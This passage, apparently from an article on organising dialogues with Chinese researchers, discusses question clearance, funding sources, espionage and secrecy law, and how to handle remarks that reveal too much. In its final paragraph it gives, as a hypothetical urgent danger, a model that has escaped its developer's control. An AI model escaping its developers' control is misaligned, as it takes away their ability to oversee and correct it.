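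Organisers can limit the damage by seeking clearance for topics and documents rather than for exact answers. They can also keep one session free of prepared questions, as long as everyone sticks to published material. If the host rejects so many questions that only general principles are left, they should consider cancelling, because a meeting that looks frank but isn't could leave both sides with false confidence.

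Still, Chinese officials already influence who attends through travel approval. Without clearance, researchers often say nothing, and one with a few cleared answers will probably say more than one with none.

### What organisers owe their guests

Foreign organisers want candour, and their funders may reward them for getting it, but a Chinese participant bears most of the legal risk. Guest and colleagues discuss mainly the harm to participants' careers and credibility, since people at home may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and say little about prosecution. Their guide predates China's 2024 revision of its secrecy law and the 2026 travel controls, but the criminal law on intelligence was already decades old when it was published.

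The invitation should include the questions, explain what the Chatham House Rule doesn't cover, and name the funder. Guest and colleagues recommend money from non-partisan foundations because Pugwash lost credibility in the United States over a donor seen as sympathetic to communism. Chinese espionage law is another reason, since a grant from a foreign defence ministry could make an ordinary workshop look much worse to an investigator.

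The chair should stop anyone who keeps pressing a Chinese guest who has declined to answer. Participants shouldn't email the guest more detailed questions after the meeting, because the guest's employer has approved only the meeting and a written reply is easy to use as evidence. Foreigners who ask such questions may also be breaking Chinese espionage law.

The hardest case is a guest who reveals more than secrecy law allows. Organisers can ask everyone to agree beforehand that a speaker may withdraw a remark and that nobody will then use or repeat it, which is stricter than the Chatham House Rule. Withdrawing the remark wouldn't undo an offence, and some listeners might break the promise if the remark revealed an urgent danger, such as a model that had escaped its developer's control. Organisers should decide before the meeting what they would do with such information and tell the guests,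 so that they can choose whether to come.
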